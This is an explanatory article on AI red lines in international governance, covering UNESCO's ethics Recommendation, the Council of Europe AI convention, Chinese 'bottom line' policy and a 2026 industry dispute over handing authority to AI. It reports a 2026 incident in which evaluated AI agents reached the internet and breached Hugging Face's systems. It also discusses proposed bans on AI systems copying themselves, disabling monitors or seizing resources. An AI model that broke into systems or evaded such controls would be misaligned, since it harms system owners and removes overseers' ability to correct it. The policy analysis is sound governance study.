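# Red lines and bottom lines for AI development in international governance

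## What a red line for AI is

A red line for artificial intelligence is a limit, stated in advance, that nobody may cross, whatever benefit they expect. Governments, United Nations bodies, companies and groups of scientists have proposed such limits since the early 2020s, and a few have become law. Some forbid particular uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Others concern what an AI system itself does, such as copying itself to another computer without permission.

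Much of the recent debate is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many proposals aim to prevent loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a statement from forty experts on a body that the UN General Assembly set up, defines it similarly, as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Other proposals start from human agency, people's ability to make decisions that take effect and to answer for them. *Drawing the Line* (2026), by the advocacy group Global Partners Digital, calls on that ground for prohibitions on systems and uses that threaten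 human rights.

A red line can appear in a binding instrument, meaning a treaty or law that creates legal duties, or in a non-binding one, such as a declaration, a recommendation or a company's voluntary promise. The wording may be identical in both, so a red line can't be judged by its wording alone. Its value depends on what exactly it forbids, whom it binds, how anyone would detect a violation, and what the consequences would be.

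Definitions of a red line for AI differ on what should happen when one is crossed. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on certain AI behaviours and uses. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) defined a red line for its 25 interviewees as a limit whose crossing should trigger a big response from developers or governments. A 2023 statement by Chinese and Western scientists, quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), set out a stronger response, under which a crossing should "mandate immediate termination" of the system and all its copies. Unlike a prohibition, a tripwire of this kind is useful only if there is still time to act after it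 is crossed.

### What the limit leaves out of the calculation

Ordinary risk management weighs harm against benefit. For example, a hospital considering a diagnostic system that sometimes errs would go ahead if the expected benefit were greater than the probability of serious harm multiplied by the size of that harm. Under this rule, a large enough benefit justifies almost any risk. A red line removes benefit from the decision. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, links the idea to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints, which holds that some acts are wrong however good their results.

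Nobody can show that a complex system will never do a forbidden thing, so someone still has to decide how low the probability, p, must be. The essay on the OECD's site follows the example of nuclear power, where an operator must prove an extraordinarily low chance of failure before starting the plant, even if no one yet knows how to design one that safe. A workable red line is therefore something like "p must stay below this figure", with the figure set by what people need for their safety. That is closer to risk management than the slogan suggests, but it differs in that the figure is not relaxed when B goes up.

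### Red lines and bottom lines

Chinese policy uses two terms, *hongxian* (red line) and *dixian* (translated as "bottom line" or "baseline"). A red line is a boundary that one must not cross, while a bottom line is a minimum condition that development must always meet.

Land and water policy best shows the difference between red lines and bottom lines, because officials there have worked with both for years. In an interview with Liu in *Ecological red lines*, the environmental researcher Peng Yingdeng compared an ecological red line to a border around an area that nobody may develop. Peng listed it alongside minimum baselines for environmental quality and upper limits on resource use. A factory owner obeys the red line by staying out of the zone, but meeting the baseline takes continuous work, because a river's water quality can decline even if nobody builds in the zone.

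Chinese officials do not always distinguish red lines from bottom lines. Dialogue Earth's *China's 'ecological red lines' unlikely to protect* recounts that the term "red line" came to public attention in 2007, when Premier Wen Jiabao promised to retain 1.8 billion mu of farmland (about 120 million hectares). That red line was a floor on the amount of farmland. Wang's *Strategic Comments and Suggestions on the Red-line State Policy of Ecological Protection* describes the ecological red line as both a strict control boundary and the bottom line of ecological security. The Belt and Road Portal's *China walks the talk in pursuing green future* calls red lines "bottom lines and lifelines".

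A red line is a means of protecting a bottom line. Officials forbid building in a wetland, for example, to keep the country's ecology from falling below a minimum. In November 2025, Li Mingzheng, China's vice-minister of justice, promised in one speech both precisely drawn legal red lines for AI and AI that develops in a "safe, reliable, and controllable manner" (China Daily, 2025). The legal prohibitions in that speech are the red lines, and controllability is the bottom line they are meant to protect.

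"Bottom line" can also refer to preparing for the worst case, a sense that "red line" lacks. President Xi Jinping favours the phrase *dixian siwei*, or bottom-line thinking. China Policy's *baseline thinking* gives the ordinary meaning as the absolute limit of some value, then describes officials using the phrase for worst cases in fields from poverty relief to epidemics. A bilingual glossary entry from Xi'an International Studies University, *百个双语词汇98底线思维* (2021), translates it as "Preparing for Worst-Case Scenarios". Weng (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, applies the idea to AI by imagining a "Chernobyl accident" of the technology, and proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning, and redundancy so that one fault does not bring down the whole system. Much of this is cautious risk management, so a foreign negotiator who takes "bottom line" to mean a prohibition may have obtained less than it seems.

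### Uses, behaviours, capabilities and development

One danger, AI help with biological weapons, can be the subject of four quite different limits.

A use line forbids people to do something with AI. For example, a use line on pathogens would make it a crime to design one with an AI model, as existing use lines forbid social scoring. A use line binds the user or the organisation that deploys the system, regardless of what the model is able to do.

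A behaviour line forbids an AI system to act in a certain way, even on request. For example, a model must refuse to give detailed help with a bioweapon, even when a user tries to trick it. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, published in March 2025, gives the everyday example of an AI agent that must not spy through webcams, even if doing so would help it carry out a legitimate request. Nine members of the Forum's council on the future of AI, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote the paper. They expect the law to enforce use lines usually by punishing people after a violation, whereas behaviour lines may also need design requirements that a developer must meet before release.

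A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. For biological weapons, the usual threshold is "meaningful uplift", which means the model significantly improves someone's ability to make one. The threshold applies even if the model has never helped anyone do so, because it concerns what the model could do.

A limit on development forbids building a certain kind of system, such as any model with expert-level skill in weaponising pathogens. Such limits are the hardest to word. *Where are the red lines for AI?*, an essay written when the language model GPT-3 was current, asks what a global law against creating "dangerous AI" would have to contain, and at what point a harmless system becomes one that nobody could stop. Most campaigners now ask for less. Fast Company (2025) described the red lines of the Global Call, a campaign for an international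 agreement, as narrow prohibitions on the most severe risks, without a general moratorium on AI.

Lawmakers have concentrated on prohibiting uses of AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that these prohibitions were more numerous and easier to enforce than those on capabilities. About half of the prohibitions on uses were in binding law, and about half named some way to detect a breach. In the international debate, campaigners have focused largely on capabilities, and want developers to have to show before release that a model lacks a given dangerous ability. The difference is likely due in part to parliaments having long experience of prohibiting conduct but very little of certifying what a machine cannot do.

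### Testing a line against the Forum's criteria

According to the Forum's paper, a behaviour line should be clear, obviously unacceptable to cross, and universal. A clear line describes behaviour that is well defined and measurable. Crossing it should do severe harm and plainly offend society's norms, and the line should hold across contexts, places and times. The paper adds that compliance should be hard, because lines are meant to improve safety engineering, and a line that a developer can satisfy with a simple filter on the model's output would not do that.

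They offer nine candidate red lines, without advocating that any become law, and concede that several fall short. The line on weapons of mass destruction lacks clarity, because whether advice on them is effective depends on what the user already knows and intends. The lines on defamation and discrimination are not universal, because the law on both differs from country to country.

The red line against breaking into computer systems looks stronger, and it can now be tested against a real case. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating reached the internet and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

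The line is mostly clear, because it depends on whether the system's owner gave permission, and the owner usually knows. Some cases are harder to judge. Security firms are paid to break into their clients' systems, so whether a sequence of commands is a breach can depend on which machine it runs on. It is more doubtful that the line meets the condition of obvious unacceptability. The Forum's paper points to property, privacy, national security and human control, but many intrusions are petty, and a line that covers them all puts guessing the password to a forgotten test server in the same category as attacking a hospital. Adding a test of severity would fix this but make the line less clear. The line probably fails the universality condition as written, because intelligence services routinely break into computers and their governments would want an exemption for AI that does the same. (The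 Forum's paper already allows for a possible military exception to its line against physical attacks on people.) The line easily meets the condition about difficulty, since a text filter does not stop an agent that can run commands.

The Hugging Face case also raises the question of whom a behaviour line binds. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, attributed the breach to the combination of a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this treats a company's misconduct as a technical mystery and sidelines corporate liability, which has a long record of working. The two views are closer than the title implies, because the panel also concluded that the immediate lesson was neglect of basic cybersecurity. But Tucker and colleagues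 have a point about drafting. The rule "AI systems must not break into computers" is addressed to a machine, which cannot pay a fine or redesign a test environment, so in law the line has to be a duty on whoever builds or runs the system.

### Why fix a limit at all

The usual argument for red lines starts from irreversible harm. After most accidents, courts award damages and engineers correct the fault. The essay on the OECD's site argues that fines, and even criminal penalties, cannot deter behaviour that ends in permanent loss of human control. Nobody would be left in a position to impose them. A defender of cost-benefit analysis can answer that a large enough harm, H, leads to the same conclusion without any absolute rule. That is right in theory, but in practice the probability, p, is a guess, and the people making it often stand to gain from a low one.

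This argument supports only some red lines. It does not support one against social scoring, for example, because a government can repeal such a scheme. The case against social scoring is that it violates people's rights while it lasts, and people who think warnings of AI catastrophe are overblown can still accept that.

Fixed limits should also resist gradual erosion. A company that reassesses its risks at every step can accept a little more each time, particularly with a competitor close behind, without ever taking a decision that looks reckless. A line fixed beforehand marks the step at which the company must stop. A former researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that red lines are "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Clever people cannot argue for an exception to a rule that leaves no room for judgement. This argument is plausible, but it rests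 on how organisations tend to behave. Whoever drew a voluntary line can also redraw it, under the same pressure that would have eroded a case-by-case judgement.

Red lines can also help rivals reach agreement. Two states might each be willing to hold back if the other did, yet have no common measure of "acceptable risk", since each makes its own estimate and distrusts the other's. A red line gives them a single public limit, and whether a state has crossed it is a yes-or-no question. The Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 proposed red lines for this purpose, as an "international coordination mechanism", in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They and others cite weapons treaties as the precedent.

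### The trouble with precision

The main objection is that a line precise enough to enforce may miss the danger it was meant to prevent. Field and colleagues asked their interviewees about red lines for AI that automates AI research, and a forecasting researcher replied that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself. If regulators set the line at a certain score on a test of research skill, a model may exceed the score and be harmless, or stay below it and be dangerous in ways the test does not measure. Developers can also train models with the test in mind.

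Red lines written in broader language are harder to apply consistently. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* found in September 2026 that existing thresholds were still largely qualitative. "Meaningful uplift", for example, identifies the right danger, but two honest regulators could disagree about whether the same model provides it.

The interviewees had other complaints. One frontier-company researcher expected verification to be "a nightmare". Another thought a line would handicap useful work if set too early and be useless if set too late. A third predicted any threshold chosen now would look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reporting, to rigid thresholds. The sample was small and not random (25 of the 182 researchers invited accepted), and the interviews date from August and September 2025. They are therefore better evidence of which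 objections exist than of how many experts hold them.

A common way to make a broad red line easier to test is to replace it with several narrow ones. The essay on the OECD's site uses the example of "power-seeking" by an AI system. Its best general definition is an action that leaves the system with "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", and most of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as "substantially". As an alternative, the essay lists special cases. A regulator might forbid a system to copy itself, break into computers, acquire money or computing power without permission, or disable its monitors. Each of these is far easier to test for than power-seeking, and together they cover the routes to power that people have thought of.

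A list of red lines does not cover routes to harm that people have not thought of. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) argues that the possible cases of forbidden outputs are endless, and that a new line is added to the list only after the harm has occurred. It proposes drawing lines around the patterns of reasoning that produce dangerous outputs, but the problem then becomes how to measure a model's reasoning. Learning from each failure is acceptable for ordinary harms, and much safety law developed that way. But the main reason for having red lines is to prevent irreversible harm, and after such harm there may be no chance to correct the list. The UN panel expects AI agents to get better at finding loopholes as they become more capable, so they will probably find the gaps.

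A long list of red lines also weakens the argument based on agreement between rivals, which depends on having a few conspicuous lines. Writing about Taiwan in *Reading Between China's Red Lines*, Roach (2026) warned that multiplying non-negotiable positions leaves less room for diplomacy and raises the risk of accidental conflict. Something similar could happen with AI if every narrow line became an ultimatum.

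Narrow lines work best where small failures come before large ones and someone records the small ones. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) pairs red lines with incident monitoring because incident reports provide the evidence for refining a line. The Hugging Face breach was a useful failure of this kind because people stopped it and regulators can now draft rules with a real case to refer to. A danger that gives no such warning would still need a broad line, despite its vagueness.

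## UNESCO's rule that AI must not replace human responsibility

The first limits on AI that almost every government accepted come from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. On 23 November 2021, its General Conference adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, whose 141 paragraphs cover topics from health care to carbon emissions. A few of its sentences read like red lines on responsibility, life-and-death decisions, and two forbidden uses of AI.

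### What the Recommendation forbids

UNESCO (2021) accepts that people will sometimes rely on AI because it works better, and leaves the choice to "cede control in limited contexts" to them, but says that "an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". The verb "can" makes this a statement about who answers for a decision, whatever part a machine played in it, rather than a prohibition. A hospital that lets software set patients' doses does not break this rule, but it cannot blame the software if a patient dies. UNESCO also says that states should make sure responsibility always traces back to a physical person or an existing legal entity, and should not give AI systems legal personality. Since a legal entity can be a company, "human responsibility" does not require that any particular person made the decision.

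The sentence on life and death is closer to a real limit. As a rule, it runs, "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". A related passage covers decisions whose effects are irreversible or hard to reverse, and asks for "final human determination" there too. "As a rule" leaves room for exceptions, and UNESCO doesn't list any. The drafters were stricter about medicine, where humans should always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, with AI only assisting. (Weapons, the most obvious case, have their own negotiations.)

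The Recommendation's two limits on use are its plainest, with no "as a rule" to qualify them: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." But it defines neither social scoring nor mass surveillance, and the scope of both limits depends on those definitions. Credit bureaus score people, for example, and a city's camera network may or may not amount to mass surveillance. When the EU later banned social scoring by law, it had to spell out conditions for what counts.

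The sentence's position also causes difficulty, because it begins with "In particular" and ends a paragraph on proportionality, the test of whether an AI method suits a legitimate aim. A government could therefore argue that its surveillance is proportionate and so not the kind UNESCO meant. That would bring back the weighing of benefits that a red line is supposed to exclude. The sentence is probably better read as a flat prohibition, because otherwise it would add nothing to the general test.

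### Strong words in a voluntary text

Treaty drafters use "shall" for a duty and "should" for encouragement. Most of the Recommendation's provisions use "should", including those on life and death decisions, social scoring and surveillance. "Shall" appears in the rule that nothing done in an AI system's life cycle may exceed what a legitimate aim requires. "Must" appears mainly where UNESCO restates human rights duties that states already have. The choice of verb has little legal effect because UNESCO, in the adopting clause, recommends that states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis".

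UN News' *193 countries adopt the first global agreement* (2021) said that UNESCO's recommendation "explicitly bans" social scoring and mass surveillance. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021), a news agency report from the same week, was more careful, stressing the word "voluntary" and noting that some UNESCO members use AI for mass surveillance.

The record of the negotiations helps explain how such governments could agree. Twenty-four independent experts wrote the first draft in 2020, and about 300 participants representing 102 member states argued over it online in April and June 2021. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021), Russia asked for the words "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought the words redundant but accepted them. When the meeting moved on to what companies should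 do, delegates cited those words as a reason not to weaken the text further. The strong language thus survived partly because the text had no legal force.

The rapporteur recorded many objections. Russia and Iran had concerns about protecting whistle-blowers, and Japan did not want to rule out legal personality for AI. No state recorded an objection to the sentences on life and death or social scoring. Perhaps every state agreed with them, but more likely some governments expected these sentences to have no consequences for them. The General Conference then adopted the text by acclamation, as UNESCO notes in its summary of key facts, so no state had to vote. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was not a member at the time and took part only as an observer. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

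States largely monitor themselves. UNESCO asks them to evaluate their AI policies "credibly and transparently", according to their own conditions, and offers two tools. Governments can use the Readiness Assessment Methodology to see how well their laws, institutions and skills prepare them for AI, and the Ethical Impact Assessment to examine a particular AI system. Russia complained that the monitoring section put too much emphasis on evaluation, which Russia did not consider UNESCO's job. The section was kept, but the readiness assessment is for "interested" states. In its press release on the adoption, UNESCO promised to ask members to report regularly on their progress.

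Reports of this kind can reveal that a state lacks a law, but they are unlikely to expose a secret surveillance programme, since the government running it also writes the report. UNESCO has no penalty for a state that crosses one of the lines. It calls on states to enact strong domestic enforcement mechanisms, so any consequences depend on national law.

### From recommendation to treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has put a similar idea into a binding treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. Article 7 requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy wherever AI systems are developed or used. The official commentary describes autonomy as people's capacity to make their own choices and says AI should not diminish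 human agency.

This obliges each state to take measures but lets it choose which. The convention doesn't list forbidden uses. On red lines, it requires only that each party assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and national defence is outside its scope. Mass surveillance by an intelligence service, probably the kind that UNESCO's critics worry about most, could therefore be exempt.

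The convention is less strict with companies than with public authorities. A state may apply the convention's principles directly to private firms or use "other appropriate measures" to address the risks those firms create. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page records that Norway chose to apply the principles directly, while Ukraine chose to use other measures. The EU will apply the principles to companies through its own AI Act.

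None of this is in force yet. In October 2026 the database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The Council of Europe says the signatories include all members of the G7 group of rich democracies, although France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the EU's signature. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council of Europe's own member states, and takes effect a little over three months after that. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three. Even if four more signatories, three of them member states, ratified in December 2026, the treaty could not take effect before April 2027. Fifteen of the signatories are member states, but none of them had ratified it two years after the signing ceremony.

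Campaigners have gone further than either text. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which a coalition of civil society groups, researchers and public figures issued in early 2026, starts by demanding that humans stay in charge and choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI. It also calls for people to have the capacity, as well as the formal authority, to understand and override these systems. It opposes building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. The declaration is not binding, but it is relevant here because it mentions capacity, which UNESCO's sentence about responsibility does not.

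### What "replacing human agency" could mean

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, often puts the principle more simply than UNESCO does. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) quotes one version: "AI must not replace human agency." Chinese policy documents make similar statements about human primacy. The slogan is hard to oppose, but at least four different things could count as replacement, and a rule against one may not cover the others.

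The mildest case is delegation, in which a person hands over a task, such as sorting post or steering a car, and takes no part in the individual decisions. UNESCO plainly allows this in limited contexts, and a rule against all delegation would forbid even thermostats. A person who chooses to delegate exercises agency in doing so, and keeps it as long as the arrangement has limits and can be ended.

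Deference is harder to see because a person still formally takes each decision, but does whatever the machine advises. An organisation can satisfy every rule about "final human determination" this way, even though the human only signs off. People can also defer sensibly, as most do with a good doctor.

Losing the power to reverse a decision is a separate problem, and it can happen in two ways. In the first, a single decision has permanent effects, as when a surgeon amputates a leg. UNESCO's rule on irreversible decisions covers this case. In the second, each decision is easy to correct, but people can no longer take back the work they handed to the AI. For example, a water company might use an AI to open and close thousands of valves a day. Any valve could be reset, but after ten years the engineers who knew how to run the network would have retired, and switching the AI off would leave the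 city without water. UNESCO's wording largely misses this second case because it concerns the effects of particular decisions, even though this case is closer to loss of control.

Finally, a society might stop depending on human choice without anyone deciding that it should. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. If AI does the work, that need weakens, and institutions can gradually move away from what people want while elections and courts carry on as before. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), fears a related outcome in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science. UNESCO mentions that AI could in the long term challenge humans' sense of agency, but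 it offers no rule against this. It is hard to see what a red line would forbid here, since there may be no single act that causes the change.

### An official who agrees 99 times in 100

Suppose a welfare office uses a model to recommend whether to grant disability benefit. An official must approve each decision and accepts 99 of every 100 recommendations. Has the model replaced the official's agency?

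The acceptance rate does not show how well an official catches the model's errors. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that the official rejects, and f the share of correct ones that the official rejects by mistake. The overall rejection rate is e × c + (1 − e) × f, which equals 1% in this office. Three very different reviews would produce that same rate. If the model is wrong in one case out of 100 and the official catches that error, c is 100%, f is zero, and the review is perfect. If the model is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and the official catches one of them, c is only 10%, and nine people get the wrong decision. If the official rejects one case in 100 more or less at random, c and f are both 1%.

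A reasonable boundary is where c is no higher than f. The official is then no more likely to reject a wrong recommendation than a correct one, so the approval no longer depends on anything in the applicant's file. Agency shrinks gradually before that point, which makes a red line hard to draw, but a regulator could set a minimum for c. The office could measure c by inserting recommendations it knows are wrong, much as airports insert images of weapons into the X-ray scans their screeners check. If it inserts 50 and the official catches five, c is about 10%.

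The manager may be the cause. An official who must clear 100 files in an eight-hour day has under five minutes for each. If a medical file takes 20 minutes to read properly, the manager who set that quota has in effect abolished the review. Rules under which officials must explain every rejection in writing, but not acceptances, also weaken the review.

UNESCO lists welfare among the fields where states should have oversight bodies monitor the effects of AI. It also says people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and put their case to a member of staff who can review and correct the decision. That right is worth more to the applicant than the first official's signature, provided the reviewer does not only consult the same model. Appeals would also give the office a rough check on c, though many people who are wrongly refused never appeal.

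None of this breaches UNESCO's sentence on ultimate human responsibility, because the office still answers for its decisions and the official's name is on the form. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has called such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. People can therefore keep all of the responsibility after losing their agency, and a rule that protects only responsibility may give managers a reason to keep a human in place to take the blame.

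### How far people defer

Recent experiments suggest that weak review of AI output is common. Shaw and Nave (2026), of the Wharton School, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some could consult an AI assistant secretly set to answer certain puzzles correctly and others incorrectly, and they did so on more than half of the puzzles. In the first of three experiments, people with the assistant scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying participants for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not remove the pattern.

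The participants were volunteers solving puzzles, with no duty to check anything, so the figures don't apply directly to a welfare office. A trained official might be more careful, or less careful after reviewing hundreds of files in a week.

An earlier Dutch study did test officials. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, comparing how closely people followed a prediction from an algorithm with how closely they followed the same prediction from a human expert. They found no extra deference to the algorithm. This is some evidence against the fear that machines have a special authority over people, but it does not show that people examined either kind of advice well. The civil servants also had unusually good reason to be wary, because they took part shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the tax authority had relied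 partly on an algorithm to pick out families for fraud checks and wrongly accused thousands of parents.

Shaw and Nave's figures also imply that access to an assistant that is right with probability q changes average accuracy by 25q − 15(1 − q) percentage points, which is positive once q exceeds 37.5%. So on tasks like these, people who defer too readily can still do better on average than people without AI, even if the AI is wrong more often than it is right. Any organisation that looks only at average results therefore has a good reason to defer to AI, and that reason gets stronger as the models improve.

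### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies have quarrelled publicly over a much larger version of the same argument. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. As Mills described the reasoning, if AI proves better than people at curing disease and averting disasters, insisting on human control would be unreasonable and perhaps wrong. Supporters of this view point to self-driving cars.

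The claim about employees rests on anonymous sources, but the report also includes public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview with the New York Times, Amodei said that in safety-critical and life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. A company spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

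Rivals took the opposite side, at least in what they said. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of people keeping agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had been making this case for some weeks. He said in a Harvard lecture that many in the industry expect AI to take over the running of institutions because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a published version of the lecture, Ball asks how people can keep control of those institutions.

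Amodei answered the same day and called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that his reply rests on a distinction between handing government to AI, which he opposes, and having AI complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks is clearly desirable in many cases. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*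 (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

Amodei's position fits UNESCO's text only in part. Refusing to trade self-determination for efficiency has the form of a true red line, since no benefit can override it. Letting AI complete tasks fits UNESCO's permission to cede control in limited contexts. But turning life-critical cases over to AI is what UNESCO asks states not to do "as a rule". Self-driving cars show that this rule needs an exception. A car braking for a pedestrian has no time to wait for a human to make the final decision, and if it kills fewer people than human drivers do, few would insist on a human at the wheel. A sensible exception would cover systems whose overall record people can check and which they can withdraw from the road, but UNESCO's text doesn't include one.

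The line between governing and completing tasks is also less firm than Amodei's reply implies. Deciding one disability claim is a task, but a system that decides every claim in a country, with no official able to overturn the results, exercises public power even though its work consists only of such tasks. The rivals' statements are firm about the principle but name no decision that AI must never make. Castro thought the executives differed less in practice than in rhetoric, and their stated positions support his view.

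Critics outside the companies doubt that the disavowals mean much. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover can reasonably be inferred from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Williams also cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handing over control. That figure is one person's estimate, and "support" is not always the right word. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes a lab employee who did not prefer a handover but could see no other outcome once superintelligence exists.

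Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, takes that resignation seriously but concludes that the only viable alternative to a handover is not to build superintelligent AI in the first place. Most AI companies know that people do not want a handover, Mowshowitz argues, but they have no better plan, and the other proposed alternatives are either worse or too unstable to last. If Mowshowitz is right, a rule about how people use such a system would come too late to protect human agency, and the line would have to be a limit on development, like the one in the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

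## China's "bottom line" and AI under human control

China's stated policy is that AI must always be under human control and that its development must rest on a "bottom line" of safety. Officials have repeated this policy since 2021 in nearly the same words, but they have changed their minds several times about who should carry it out.

### From users' rights to a duty on states

In September 2021 an expert committee under China's science ministry published the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence. The committee wrote that people may decline an AI service, that they may leave an interaction with an AI or halt a system at any time, and that AI should always be under human control. This is still the easiest version of human control to test, because it only requires checking whether a customer can stop the system. The norms apply to anyone who researches, supplies, manages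 or uses AI, but they carry no penalties.

Two years later, China's Global AI Governance Initiative assigned the duty to "R&D entities", meaning the companies and laboratories that build AI. India's World, a foreign affairs magazine, describes the Initiative as a case for balancing innovation with safety while attending to the concerns of emerging economies, so control was one of several aims. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, also lists "safety and controllability" among other principles, including respect for national sovereignty and a focus on development.

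Xi Jinping gave the formula its present form at the next conference, on 17 July 2026. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "strengthen the line of security" and "ensure that AI is always under human control". The Chair's Statement, released the same day, has nearly the same sentence. In both, the responsible party is "we", which in practice means governments. The Chair's Statement does not mention the user's right to switch the system off, which was prominent in 2021.

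The formula loses some of its meaning in English. The Chinese phrase in the statement is *zhulao anquan dixian*, roughly "build the safety bottom line solidly", as one would build a dyke. The verb suits a bottom line better than a red line, since people can keep strengthening a dyke for years. Xi's translators, almost certainly working from the same phrase, wrote "line of security" and lost the idea of a minimum. *Anquan* covers both safety from accidents and security from enemies. English translators have to choose between the two, and in both texts they chose "security", so an English reader may think of hackers and hostile states where a Chinese reader would also think of a malfunctioning model.

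### Points 7 to 9 of the Chair's Statement

Four of the statement's fifteen points are mainly about danger. The others cover topics such as innovation, energy, data, trade and help for poorer countries.

Point 7 of the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), in the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's official English text, sets the general rule that governments should manage AI in tiers according to risk, "secure the bottom line of security" and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". "Always" is stricter than UNESCO's "as a rule", but the drafters did not define control. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. The ordinary Chinese word, *shikong*, can mean either that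 the thing itself stops behaving according to rules or people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to manage it.

The choice between the two senses affects how real incidents are judged. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026 were out of control in the first sense, since nobody had told them to do it. In the second sense, they were out of control only briefly, if at all, because people found and stopped them. A government could therefore describe the incident as a breach of point 7 or as proof that human control works.

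Point 8 links frontier models to threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It calls on the world's leading AI companies to proceed prudently and fit their models with "necessary guardrails", but does not specify any guardrail or who would judge what is necessary. Many of these companies are American, and China has no authority over what they do at home.

Point 9 deals with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions. In English, agents "must operate with clearly defined decision-making authority and behavioral boundaries", and someone must be able to trace what they did. The Chinese text, which CCTV News published as *2026世界人工智能大会主席声明（全文）* (2026), has *yingdang*, the usual word for "should". Anyone who reads only the English will think the statement stricter than it is. (*Yingdang* can express a real duty in a Chinese statute, but this is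 not a statute.)

Of the three points, point 9 comes closest to limiting what a machine may decide, but it requires only that an agent's authority be clearly defined. A bank that authorised its agent to approve loans of any size would comply. UNESCO at least said that people should normally make life-and-death decisions themselves.

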